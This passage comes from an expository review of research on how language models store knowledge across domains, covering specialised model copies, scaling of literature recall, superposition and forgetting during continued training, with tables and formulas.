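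Seto and colleagues included *E_Δ* because they assume that limited capacity stops a model from learning every domain fully. The formula's good fit supports the existence of such a gap but can't confirm its cause, because interference that weakened as models grew would produce the same curve.

The formula also shows when splitting becomes worthwhile. A developer with a few more tokens to train on can use them all on the seed, or can make 16 copies and train each on a sixteenth of them. Splitting is better once one token from a domain lowers that domain's loss by more than 16 shared tokens do. Since the clusters are about equal in size, those 16 shared tokens include, on average, one from the domain itself, so splitting becomes better when the other fifteen start to raise the domain's loss overall.

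Larger models reach the break-even point later, and for the smaller sizes the number of tokens needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. That fits the capacity explanation, since a model with more capacity takes longer to fill. A developer with a large budget should continue shared training past the break-even point before splitting, because the copies will then start from a better model. As the budget grows, the best shared phase uses more tokens but a smaller fraction of the total.

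When the researchers fitted the formula only to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. Nobody has checked it on models near the size of today's largest.

### What the copies gained

For models with 1.3 billion parameters, Seto and colleagues set a budget of 720 billion tokens. Following the formula, they trained the seed on 340 billion, which left about 24 billion for each copy. They then measured perplexity on five specialised collections from the Pile and sent each collection to a single copy:

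| Collection | Joint model | Specialised copy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 11.01 | 9.92 |
| Mathematics exercises (DM Math) | 8.14 | 7.81 |
| Legal texts (FreeLaw) | 5.76 | 4.85 |
| Program code (GitHub) | 3.74 | 3.42 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 7.90 | 7.25 |

The average improvement was 9.33%, ranging from 4% in mathematics to about 16% in law. Some of the improvement may reflect style rather than knowledge.

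The gains were smaller on eight question-answering benchmarks. The average score rose from 62.3% to 64.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter models and from 64.2% to 65.6% for the 2.7-billion ones. A joint model with 6.7 billion parameters and the same training compute scored 65.1%, slightly below the 2.7-billion copies. The largest gain was 5.1 points, for the 2.7-billion copies on difficult school science questions. On MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects, the gains were only 1.5 and 1.1 points. The 2.7-billion copies did slightly worse than the joint model on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

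Seto and colleagues also estimate that at large budgets a joint model would need up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the copies. This is compatible with a difference of only 2 points on a benchmark, because when a model's loss has almost stopped falling, even a small further improvement takes an enormous amount of data.

A single model was still the better choice in several cases. At every model size, joint training gave better results early on, and splitting helped only later. Splitting 1.3-billion-parameter models at the very start gave much worse results than joint training at budgets of 120, 240 and 360 billion tokens. With a shared phase of about 40 billion tokens, the copies roughly matched joint training. But models with 125 million parameters, trained for up to 200 billion tokens, did better as copies even without a shared phase. A small model trained for that long has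 probably run out of capacity, as in the phonebook test.

The effect of shared training also depends on how similar the domains are. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on pairs of clusters. As the shared phase took more of the training budget, the loss mostly rose for the most distant pair and for a pair at medium distance, but fell for the closest pair. This matches the phonebook results, where sharing helped most when the books had the same entries. Joint training may therefore be the better choice for two fields such as cardiology and pharmacology, even when it isn't for pharmacology and contract law.

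### Separate parts for separate domains

Earlier researchers had separated domains less completely. *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) introduced DEMix, a design in which each feed-forward layer has eight versions, or experts, one per domain, and the rest of the network is shared. During training, a document's source determines which expert processes it, so medical papers update the medical experts and court opinions update the legal ones.

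This let the researchers test where the model stores a domain's knowledge, by switching off that domain's expert and measuring perplexity on the domain's text. They compared the result with that of a model trained from scratch without the domain. In the smallest model, average perplexity was 18.2 with every expert on, 28.5 with the relevant expert off, and 30.6 for the model that had never seen the domain. On medical papers the figures were 12.4, 18.6 and 21.9. Most of what the model had learnt about a domain was thus in that domain's expert, although the shared layers had seen the same text. The separation also prevents forgetting. When the researchers added eight experts for new domains and froze the rest of the network, perplexity on the original domains did not rise at any model size.

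However, storing domains together doesn't necessarily harm a model that can store them separately. At the smallest size, a joint model trained on equal amounts of each domain had an average perplexity of 19.9, and DEMix lowered this to 17.8. At the largest size, with 1.3 billion parameters for the joint model and 7 billion for DEMix, perplexity fell only from 13.6 to 13.4. A joint model given a label naming the domain also reached 13.4. When each text went only to its own domain's expert, the largest DEMix model did worse than an ordinary joint model on general web pages, news and Reddit comments. Those sources are so varied that training on the other domains probably helps.

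Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) went further in *Branch-Train-Merge*, the direct forerunner of the Apple method, and trained a complete model for each domain. They spent half of the compute on a shared seed model, copied it eight times and trained each copy on one domain. At test time they combined the copies' predictions, giving more weight to those whose domain seemed more likely to match the text. With 1.3 billion parameters per model, perplexity on the training domains was 13.0, against 14.2 for a joint model trained for the same number of updates. The timing of the split made little difference as long as the shared phase took between 20% and 80% of the updates.

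Both methods relied on labels for the source of each text. *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (Gururangan, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels with automatic clustering, as the Apple team later did. With up to 168 billion tokens of further training, 16 clusters worked best, because using more clusters left too little text for each copy of the model.

### More room or less conflict?

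The sixteen copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter model have 20.8 billion parameters in total. They can't store sixteen times as much distinct material as one model, because they all start with the same knowledge from the seed, but they still have far more capacity. Seto and colleagues matched compute but not total parameters.

None of these studies matches both total parameters and training compute when it compares joint and separate models, but one shows that many more parameters can bring only a very small gain in performance. *No Need to Talk* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2024) trained 32 separate models of 335 million parameters each, without a shared seed. Together they reached a perplexity of 9.07, against 9.11 for a single model with 1.3 billion parameters, although they had about eight times as many parameters and used slightly more training compute. This near-tie doesn't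 rule out interference in the single model, because the small models duplicated much of their learning.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out the extra parameters as an explanation by repeating their procedure with the text divided at random, so that each of the eight copies trained on a mixture of all the domains. Perplexity was 17.4, far worse than the joint model's 14.2. They conclude that domain specialisation is crucial and that a larger total size is not enough. The 2023 clustering experiments likewise found that random clusters did much worse than meaningful ones.

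These controls show that combining several models doesn't automatically help, but they don't rule out limited capacity as an explanation. Copies trained on random samples all have to cover every domain, so they store much of the same material and waste most of the extra capacity, whereas copies trained on separate domains can use it to store different material. Limited capacity therefore predicts the same result as interference.

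In another test, they averaged the parameters of the eight copies into one model of the original size. With equal weights for all copies, perplexity rose to 18.0, again worse than the joint model. Weighted averages did better, at 13.4, but each domain needed its own weights. The advantage over joint training disappeared when a single set of parameters had to serve every domain. However, plain averaging is a crude way to combine models, and Ai2's BAR joins its experts differently.

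Jelassi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the capacity explanation. They compared ordinary models with mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of the experts. On their phonebook task, the amount a model could memorise depended on its total parameters, even if only a small fraction were active at a time, and scores on world-knowledge questions followed the same pattern. On commonsense and mathematics tests, adding experts helped less than making the whole network wider. This may explain why the Apple copies gained so little on question answering, where the sixteen 1.3-billion-parameter copies only matched one joint model with 2.7 billion parameters. Most of the eight benchmarks in that comparison test commonsense or school science.

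Many of today's large models are mixtures of experts, so the most relevant Apple result is a short test in the appendix. Seto and colleagues split a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion parameters, 0.7 billion of them active for each token. The copies had lower perplexity on all 16 clusters, but by only 2.2% on average. One cluster improved by 12%, and the other fifteen by about 1.4% on average. The capacity explanation predicts a smaller gain here, because a mixture-of-experts model already has more capacity for the same compute. But these figures are for clusters of web text, and the 9.33% was for collections from the Pile, so they aren't directly comparable.

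A clearer test would compare the sixteen copies with a joint mixture-of-experts model with the same 20.8 billion total parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, trained on the same number of tokens. If the copies still performed better, interference would be the more likely reason.

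## How well models recall the literature of 24 topics

The experiments described so far used models trained for the purpose, most of them small. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues instead tested 38 already trained models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, to see how much their knowledge varies between topics.

The 24 topics fall into six groups, each running from broad to narrow. The health group runs from health (8.5 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex) through infectious disease (470,000) and malaria prevention (13,000) to insecticide-treated bed nets (1,300). The narrowest of the 24 topics, preventing school dropout in rural areas, has 32 works.

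Each model had to list ten scholarly references on each topic from memory, and together the models produced 8,913. An automated checker, SourceVerify, searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other catalogues, and compared the title, authors, year, venue and identifier with what it found. Correct details raised a reference's score and wrong ones lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a rating of the reference's relevance to get a quality score between 0 and 1. In a sample of 301 human ratings, the checker agreed with the reviewers 94.4% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors carried out this validation.

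Average quality ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3 8B to 0.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models also recalled lesser-known work. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

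### Twice the size for a tenth of the literature

Smith and colleagues fitted one formula to the results of 16 dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters:

quality = *σ*(*α* · log₁₀ *P* + *β* · log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fitted coefficients are *α* = 1.48, *β* = 0.46 and *γ* = −5.19.

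For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 4 − 5.19, or about −0.62, which gives a quality of 0.35. For a topic with 1,000 works, the sum is 0.46 lower and the quality is 0.25. To make up the difference, log₁₀ *P* has to rise by 0.46/1.48, or 0.31, so the model needs 10^0.31, or about two, times as many parameters, which is 143 billion. A topic with a hundredth of the literature needs a model about four times as large for the same quality. When the researchers measured recall by counting correct titles, a topic with a tenth of the literature needed a model 1.8 times as large.

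These factors add up for very narrow topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Based on the paper's printed coefficients, a dense model would need about 33 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school dropout, about twenty times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The paper gives a figure of about 50 trillion, which does not follow from those coefficients. Both figures are far outside the range of the data.

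The formula explains 60% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the size of the literature adds 18%. The paper also reports 74–94% within single model families, but those fits use only three to six models each. They also appear to relate model size to each model's average over all topics, and averaging removes much of the variation found across the 384 combinations. For such averages, model size alone explains 79% of the variance across all four families.

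Much of the remaining variation comes from how developers trained their models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, far above Qwen3 8B, a model of the same size, and above the larger Gemma 3 27B, which scored 0.22.

### More concepts than dimensions

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition. A network represents a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions. To retrieve the concept, it measures how strongly its current internal state points in that direction. Two concepts whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other's measurements. But a flat sheet has room for only two directions at right angles, and a space with *N* dimensions has room for only *N*. A network that learns more concepts than it has dimensions must let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

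Superposition causes little interference at first, because random directions in a large space are almost at right angles. Their typical overlap in *N* dimensions is about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. A network can therefore hold far more than *N* concepts, but retrieving one adds some noise from the others.

Rare concepts are the first to become irretrievable. Suppose the noise from overlap with other concepts is 0.01, a common concept has a signal of 0.05 and a rare one has a signal of 0.005. The network can retrieve the common concept but not the rare one, whose signal is weaker than the noise. In a network with 90,000 dimensions, the noise falls to about 0.003, and the rare concept becomes retrievable. Mentioning the rare concept more often in the training text would also help, by strengthening its signal.

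In Smith and colleagues' account, interference results from limited capacity. Concepts disturb each other because the model has too few dimensions to keep them apart, and the disturbance shrinks as the model grows. This makes the two causes harder to separate. The account treats the overlaps between concepts as random, so they don't depend on subject matter, and a thousand legal concepts would disturb a chemical one as much as a thousand medical concepts would. The harm could depend on which domains are combined only if the concepts of two fields overlapped more than random directions do, a possibility the account doesn't include.

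### From overlap to the formula

The formula follows from superposition only with several further assumptions. Rank the concepts in a topic from the most to the least common. By Zipf's law, a regularity of natural language, the frequency of the *k*-th concept is proportional to *k*^−*z*. The researchers estimated *z* at 1.23 from the concepts in OpenAlex. They then assume that a larger literature raises all these frequencies in proportion to *S*^*d*, and that a concept's signal is its frequency to the power *b*. The model recalls every concept down to the rank *k* at which the signal has fallen to the level of the noise. Leaving out constants, this gives:

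(*S*^*d* · *k*^−*z*)^*b* = 1/√*N*

Solving for *k* shows that the number of concepts recalled is proportional to *S*^(*d*/*z*) · *N*^(1/(2*zb*)). If *N* is a power of the parameter count *P*, the logarithm of the number recalled is a constant plus a multiple of log *P* plus a multiple of log *S*, which is the expression inside the brackets of the fitted formula.

The three power laws, for signal, dimensions and topic frequency, are assumptions. The data can't test them separately, because only combinations of their exponents affect the result. The S-shaped curve is also a choice, and it keeps quality between 0 and 1.

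The noise term is a simplification too. It is the typical overlap between two concepts, but the total noise also depends on how many other concepts are active and how strong they are. The formula therefore has no term for how much else the model has learnt, so it can't predict whether adding legal texts to the training data would make the model worse at chemistry.

The good fit also doesn't distinguish superposition from other explanations, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. Any process that stores common facts first and lets larger models store rarer ones would produce a similar curve. The threshold frequencies that Gu and colleagues found in controlled training are also consistent with this curve, and they explained those thresholds by competition for capacity, without invoking overlap.

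### Famous works and small literatures

The number of works on a topic is only a proxy for what the models read. A larger literature adds new facts as well as more mentions of old ones, so the facts in a topic with a tenth of the works are not ten times rarer. This may be why the factor of two is much smaller than the sixfold increase in size that Gu and colleagues' formula requires for a fact ten times rarer.

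The models also chose which references to list. On health, a model could pick ten famous works out of 8.5 million, whereas ten references on rural school dropout would be almost a third of the works on that topic in OpenAlex. A model that could recall every paper equally well would therefore still do better on broad topics, because it could recall more papers and choose among them. This probably explains some of the effect of *S*.

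*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) hints that famous works matter more for recall than the subject does. In a small test with 100 generated references from twenty research areas, accuracy was highest for vision transformers and diffusion models, two popular techniques for handling images. The paper attributes such differences to landmark papers, since accuracy was higher in areas with a few very highly cited works than in newer or more fragmented ones.

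### A second measurement with 1,400 questions

Asking the model set questions removes that problem, because the model no longer chooses what to recall. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a museum opened or the speciality of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and size alone explained 91% of the variance.

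Part of this close fit comes from the way Li selected the questions. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity, according to which of six models of increasing size could answer them. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if Qwen 3 32B answered it correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B did not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that one of these models got right and a larger one got wrong. This removes ambiguous questions but also favours questions on which model size matters.

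Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that depends heavily on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Better training has thus made models much better at reasoning, but they don't store noticeably more rare facts per parameter, as we would expect if their capacity is limited.

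For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters active for each token. Smith and colleagues' results also followed total size, and both findings agree with the phonebook experiments of Jelassi and colleagues.

Models' knowledge can also be uneven within one field. On average, models recognised 44% of the researchers in programming languages but 18% of those in computer architecture, although the architecture researchers had slightly more citations. Li suspects that tutorials, blog posts and course materials explain the gap, but did not measure them. Citations and a related index of publication record together explained only about 35% of the variation between individual researchers.

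Even a famous subject can have little-known details. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding or opening year 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened, so a count of all the works on a topic doesn't show how many of them contain a particular detail.

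### What the largest models know now

The largest general models have recently improved a great deal at factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 difficult questions in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models answer without tools, and the main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which rewards admitting ignorance over guessing. In November 2025, the highest accuracy was 39%, for Grok 4 and GPT-5.

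On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67%. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy, and Claude Fable 5.2 still answers 79% correctly. Its net score is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. It declines to answer the remaining 9% or gives only a partly correct answer.

No single model led in every field in 2025. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net scores in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. Size alone wouldn't explain why different models lead in different fields, so the choice of training data probably plays a part, as does each model's willingness to guess. These results can't show whether models know law better than medicine, because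 the chart by field rescales the scores within each field and the questions were not matched for difficulty across fields.

Facts from obscure web pages are still harder for models to recall. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The questions came from pages that the usual quality filters would remove from training data. The best of 32 models, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and failed completely on only 2.4%. On most of the rest, it gave only one account. Pan and colleagues found that models were more likely to give both accounts when the less common one appeared in more documents. A model may still have stored an account that it leaves out, since models can encode facts that they fail to recall.

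### Recalling facts and deriving answers

A model can also answer a specialised question by working out what it hasn't stored. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them when it could search the web and write programs.

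In one problem, the agent has to calculate the Page time, a quantity from the theory of black holes, for a particular arrangement in four dimensions. A published paper treats a similar case in five. The agent must recall or find the paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could both search the web, but they made a mistake in the derivation by using the paper's five-dimensional formulas without the necessary changes.

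Without web search, Astra still solved 46 problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped only from 27 to 25. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Their best evidence is a problem whose notation a human could not understand without reading an earlier paper. But an agent that can derive a formula doesn't need to have memorised it, so the scores alone can't show how much the agents relied on memory. Each agent also attempted the problems only once, so small differences between the scores with and without search are unreliable.

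Reasoning helps much less with isolated facts. In Li's tests, letting models reason before answering raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, and the benefit disappeared on the most obscure questions. A model can often derive a physics formula from more common ones, so it can cover more of physics than it has stored. But it must either have a compound's melting point or the date of a minor court ruling in its parameters or look it up.

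## Training on one domain after another

In sequential training, researchers can test a saved copy of the model after each domain to see which stage lowered its performance.

In an early study from Amazon, *An Empirical Investigation Towards Efficient Multi-Domain Language Model Pre-training*, Arumae, Sun and Bhatia (2020) compared BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, with BioBERT, a version that other researchers had trained further on biomedical papers. After both models were fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, BERT scored 57.8 and BioBERT 37.8. Arumae and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on one pass through more than 4 billion tokens of biomedical papers. Its average score on general tasks fell from 88.3 to 84.4, while its average on biomedical tasks rose only from 74.7 to 75.7.

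Most of this loss was avoidable. A method called elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty to the loss for every parameter that moves away from its old value:

*λ* · *F* · (*θ* − *θ_0*)²

Here *θ_0* is the parameter's value before the biomedical training and *θ* is its current value. *F* estimates how much the parameter matters for general text, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, the general average stayed at about 88 and the biomedical average rose to between 75.9 and 77.3. Arumae and colleagues concluded that one model can learn several domains in sequence and still work well in all of them.

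Forgetting doesn't explain the whole drop, however. When RoBERTa was trained further on general and biomedical text together, its general average still fell to 86.2, more than half of the full drop. The scores may also understate forgetting, because fine-tuning on each task gives a model a chance to relearn what it has lost.

### 159 domains in two orders

Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on a much longer series of 159 domains, which ranged from Wikipedia pages on nutrition to research papers on number theory and contained 6.6 billion tokens in total. Each model made one pass through each domain. They used two orders. In one, each domain led to a similar one, starting with Wikipedia pages on culture, the domain most like GPT-2's original training text, and moving on to research papers later. The other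 order was random.

The table gives average perplexity over all the domains. "When learnt" means the researchers tested the model on each domain just after training it on that domain, and "at the end" means they tested it after the whole series. For comparison, they also trained a fresh copy of the base model on each domain alone.

| Parameters | Base model | Fresh copies | Similar order, when learnt | Similar order, at the end | Random order, when learnt | Random order, at the end |
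|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 27.90 | 20.36 | 19.46 | 27.52 | 21.04 | 22.47 |
| 345 million | 21.54 | 18.58 | 16.58 | 20.11 | 16.84 | 19.01 |
| 774 million | 18.89 | 14.43 | 14.33 | 18.68 | 15.13 | 17.19 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.36 | 12.43 | 12.28 | 15.29 | 13.89 | 15.24 |

In the similar order, the models learnt each domain better than the fresh copies did, presumably because the domains just before it had prepared them. In the random order, all but the 345-million-parameter model mostly did worse than the fresh copies. But the similar order also led to more forgetting. The smallest model lost nearly all its gains in the similar order, while it kept most of them in the random order. The order hardly affected the largest model's final result. No final model was worse on average than its base model, so all of this forgetting was a loss of recent gains.

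When similar domains were placed next to each other, training on a domain also improved the models on domains up to about 30 places back, but made them worse on older ones. Perplexity on past domains rose sharply when the series moved from Wikipedia to research papers. When Yıldız and colleagues put the research papers first instead, the final model was much worse on the papers and better on Wikipedia, as expected if models forget what they learned earlier.

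In the random order, physics domains come up often, so later training probably refreshes what the model learnt earlier, much as replay would. This worked best for research papers, which supplied about five times as much text as Wikipedia. As the random series went on, the smallest model even improved on research fields it hadn't yet been trained on, but it stayed worse than the base model on Wikipedia domains it hadn't yet been trained on.

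Model size had a less regular effect. The smallest model generally gained and lost the most, but the 774-million-parameter model retained older domains less well than the 345-million and 1.5-billion models. Forgetting also became more severe later in the random series. The researchers suggest that the models were becoming saturated, which would make limited capacity part of the cause. But they tested only one random order, so the domains that came late in it could also be responsible.

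RoBERTa, by contrast, forgot little or nothing, and even training on unrelated domains seemed to help. These results are hard to interpret, because the larger RoBERTa model had much worse perplexity than the smaller one before this training began. RoBERTa had also seen Wikipedia in its original training, possibly including some of the same pages.

### When a worse score isn't lost knowledge

Öncel, Bethge and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Odyssey in LLMs*, found that training a model on a domain doesn't always improve its predictions in that domain. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, OLMo 1B and LLaMA 7B on single domains from the same collection, and tested each copy on unseen text from its own domain. Perplexity improved on the research fields they report but got worse on the Wikipedia domains. They chose the domains with the largest changes in either direction, so the typical effect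 is smaller.

The more a domain resembled the model's original training data, the more likely further training was to worsen perplexity. Gururangan and colleagues similarly found that adaptation helped RoBERTa most where the new text differed most from the old. A model that already predicts encyclopedia-like text well can gain little from more of it, but restarting training can still disturb the model and raise its perplexity.

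In OLMo, most of the rise in perplexity came from a few tokens unrelated to the subject, especially line breaks. Training on particle physics made the word "asymptotic" easier to predict and "specifically" harder. Perplexity can therefore rise because of changes in layout and style, even if the model has lost no facts. Yıldız and colleagues measured forgetting mainly by perplexity, so some of the forgetting they found may reflect such changes.

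The timing of a test can also mislead. In *Efficient Domain Continual pretraining by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained OpenLlama-3B on 50 billion tokens of medical web text. Its average score on four medical tests fell during the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and ended at 37.4%, slightly above the initial 36.2%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles about medical terms, however, fell steadily from the start. The model was apparently learning about medicine even as it temporarily got worse at answering medical questions. Scores on commonsense tests also dipped and recovered, and the researchers saw similar curves with a smaller model and with legal text.

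Researchers had already seen such dips in image models and called them the stability gap. The explanation treats each training update as the sum of two parts, one that reduces the loss on new material and one that preserves older abilities. At first the model predicts the new material badly, so the first part dominates and general skills such as following instructions get worse. This raises the loss on the ordinary language in the medical text, so the second part grows until it restores those skills. Guo and colleagues support this with evidence that is indirect at best. They found that the lower layers of the network initially changed proportionally more than the upper layers, which they associate with higher-level skills.

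The medical scores are also weak evidence about knowledge, because on three of the four tests the base model got 25–26% right, about what guessing would achieve with four options. Whatever the explanation for the dip, an evaluation soon after the start of a new stage may show a loss that would disappear with further training. The dip is also partly avoidable. The same model reached 40.7% after 20 billion tokens when trained on a smaller and more clearly medical set of texts, repeated several times and mixed with general text.

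### Counting forgotten questions

Average scores can hide forgetting too, because a model may lose one fact and gain another. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models' answers to individual questions before and after a stage of training. They counted questions that went from right to wrong as forgotten, and those that went from wrong to right as gained.

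Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so some of these changes are luck. Suppose a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly before training and a share *b* afterwards, with *k* options per question. A guess among *k* options fails *k* − 1 times as often as it succeeds, so the wrong answers imply that about (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all answers were lucky guesses. If these turn wrong at the model's later error rate, the share forgotten by chance is:

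(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) · (1 − *b*)

If a model's accuracy on questions with four options falls from 80% to 70%, guessing alone should change 0.2/3 × 0.3, or 2%, of its answers from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount from the measured forgetting.

They applied the method to two specialised families that Alibaba made by continued pretraining of its general Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen2.5-Coder models forgot 6.8% of the questions at 3 billion parameters, 7.6% at 7 billion, 8.0% at 14 billion and 6.4% at 32 billion. Larger models forgot less only as a proportion of the questions they could genuinely answer beforehand. The 3-billion model lost about 13% of those, and the 32-billion model about 9%. The only mathematics model in the comparison, with 7 billion parameters, forgot 12.9% of all the questions, or about 21% of those it could genuinely answer beforehand. It did worst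 on the liberal arts, forgetting 20.0% of the questions, against 7.0% for the Coder model of the same size.

The 7-billion-parameter Coder model gained 6.2% of the questions (wrong before further training, right after) and forgot 7.6% (right before, wrong after), so its average score hardly changed. Some of these changes are noise, because the models' word choices were partly random. One 32-billion-parameter model that further training had barely altered still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% gains.

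Measured forgetting also depended on the prompt. The Coder models forgot fairly little when the prompt included a few worked examples, but seemed to forget a great deal with an ordinary chat prompt. Often they had answered the chat prompt and then kept writing program code, which made the answer hard to find, so part of the measured loss is a change in how the models respond. These models are also finished products whose developer chose the data and settings carefully, and careless continued pretraining could cause far more forgetting.

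### A fall from a higher peak

An experiment with four areas of mathematics produced much larger numbers. In *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on problems with worked solutions in algebra, then counting and probability, then geometry, and finally intermediate algebra. They made five passes through each area, using these problems rather than the ordinary text used in continued pretraining.

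Afterwards, Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, had fallen from 63.0 to 7.6, and Llama's from 67.5 to 46.4. Average forgetting over the first three areas was 42.4 points for Qwen and 4.4 for Llama. The average leaves out the fourth area because no training followed it. Forgetting on an area is the highest score the model reached at any stage from its training on that area onwards, minus its final score, so it doesn't compare the final model with the base model.

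The final scores on those three areas averaged 22.0% for Qwen and 23.0% for Llama. Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives average peaks of 64.4% for Qwen and 27.3% for Llama, so Qwen fell much further to reach almost the same level. Across all four areas, Qwen's average fell from 26.3% in the base model to 20.0% after training, while Llama's rose from 8.7% to 20.3%.

It's also unlikely that training on harder word problems made Qwen forget how to solve simple ones. The tests cut off every answer after 512 tokens, so a change in the length or format of the answers could account for some of the sharp drop on GSM8K. Qwen's other general scores fell much less. Its MMLU score, for example, fell from 65.5 to 57.2.

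The proposed remedy adds a hint to each problem during training, but not during testing. The model summarises the worked solution as a general procedure, such as "rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve, check", then looks in a growing library for a similar procedure to use as the hint. This is meant to help the model connect new material to methods it already uses. The remedy reduced Qwen's forgetting from 42.4 to 7.1 points and brought its GSM8K score back up to 39.2.

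However, most of that reduction came from a lower peak. With the remedy, Qwen's average peak on the first three areas was 35.6% instead of 64.4%, while its final average was 28.5%, only 6.4 points higher than without it. Its final average over all four areas was 25.1%, still slightly below the untouched base model's. But simply training less wasn't enough when Liu and colleagues tested it. A deliberately undertrained copy kept more of the earlier areas but did badly on the last one and on related mathematics.

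The same two base models forgot very little in another series, which covered household tasks in a text game, online shopping and answering questions by searching. Forgetting was 1.5 points for both, and Qwen's GSM8K score stayed at 63.0. This series used reinforcement learning, which rewards good actions, but it also used a tenth of the learning rate and one pass instead of five, so the difference in forgetting can't be attributed to the training method alone.

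### What the model learns next

To separate these influences, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Domain Gap*, kept the model and the skill the same and varied the later training. They taught mathematics to two copies of Qwen3-4B, one by imitation of worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. They then trained each copy for ten more steps on one of three sets of text. The table shows the share of its mathematics score that each copy kept, averaged over three tests.

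| Next training data | Copy that imitated solutions | Copy that learnt by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions to mathematics problems | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| Faulty program code | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| News summaries | 72.6% | 95.0% |

The base model would score about 53% on this scale because it could already do some mathematics. A score of 50% therefore means that a copy had lost everything it gained from the mathematics training. After training on the news summaries, the copy trained by reinforcement learning had lost about a tenth of its gain, while the other copy had lost more than half.

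Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method changed the parameters. Reinforcement learning and imitation moved the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, although their scores were similar. Reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions. Keeping only the eight strongest directions in each block of parameters preserved 83% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 27% of the gain from imitation. Training on an unrelated domain may leave those few directions unchanged, while training on the same skill can alter them. The source of the solutions also seems to matter, because a copy that imitated correct solutions from the reinforcement-trained model kept much of the same robustness in other domains.

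The mathematics and code in the table were deliberately wrong and the summaries were not, so the table doesn't show that similar domains are more harmful. In the experiments with GPT-2, training on similar, ordinary text improved recent domains. The two results are consistent if similarity determines how strongly new training affects an old skill, and the content determines whether it helps or harms. The calculation by Palit and colleagues predicts the same for single facts, where greater overlap changes the old fact more, in either direction. Ten steps is also a very short stage, so longer training might have repaired some of these losses. Others can be prevented. Elastic weight consolidation, which Arumae and colleagues had used six years earlier, raised the share kept after training on the wrong solutions from about 50% to between 75% and 77%.

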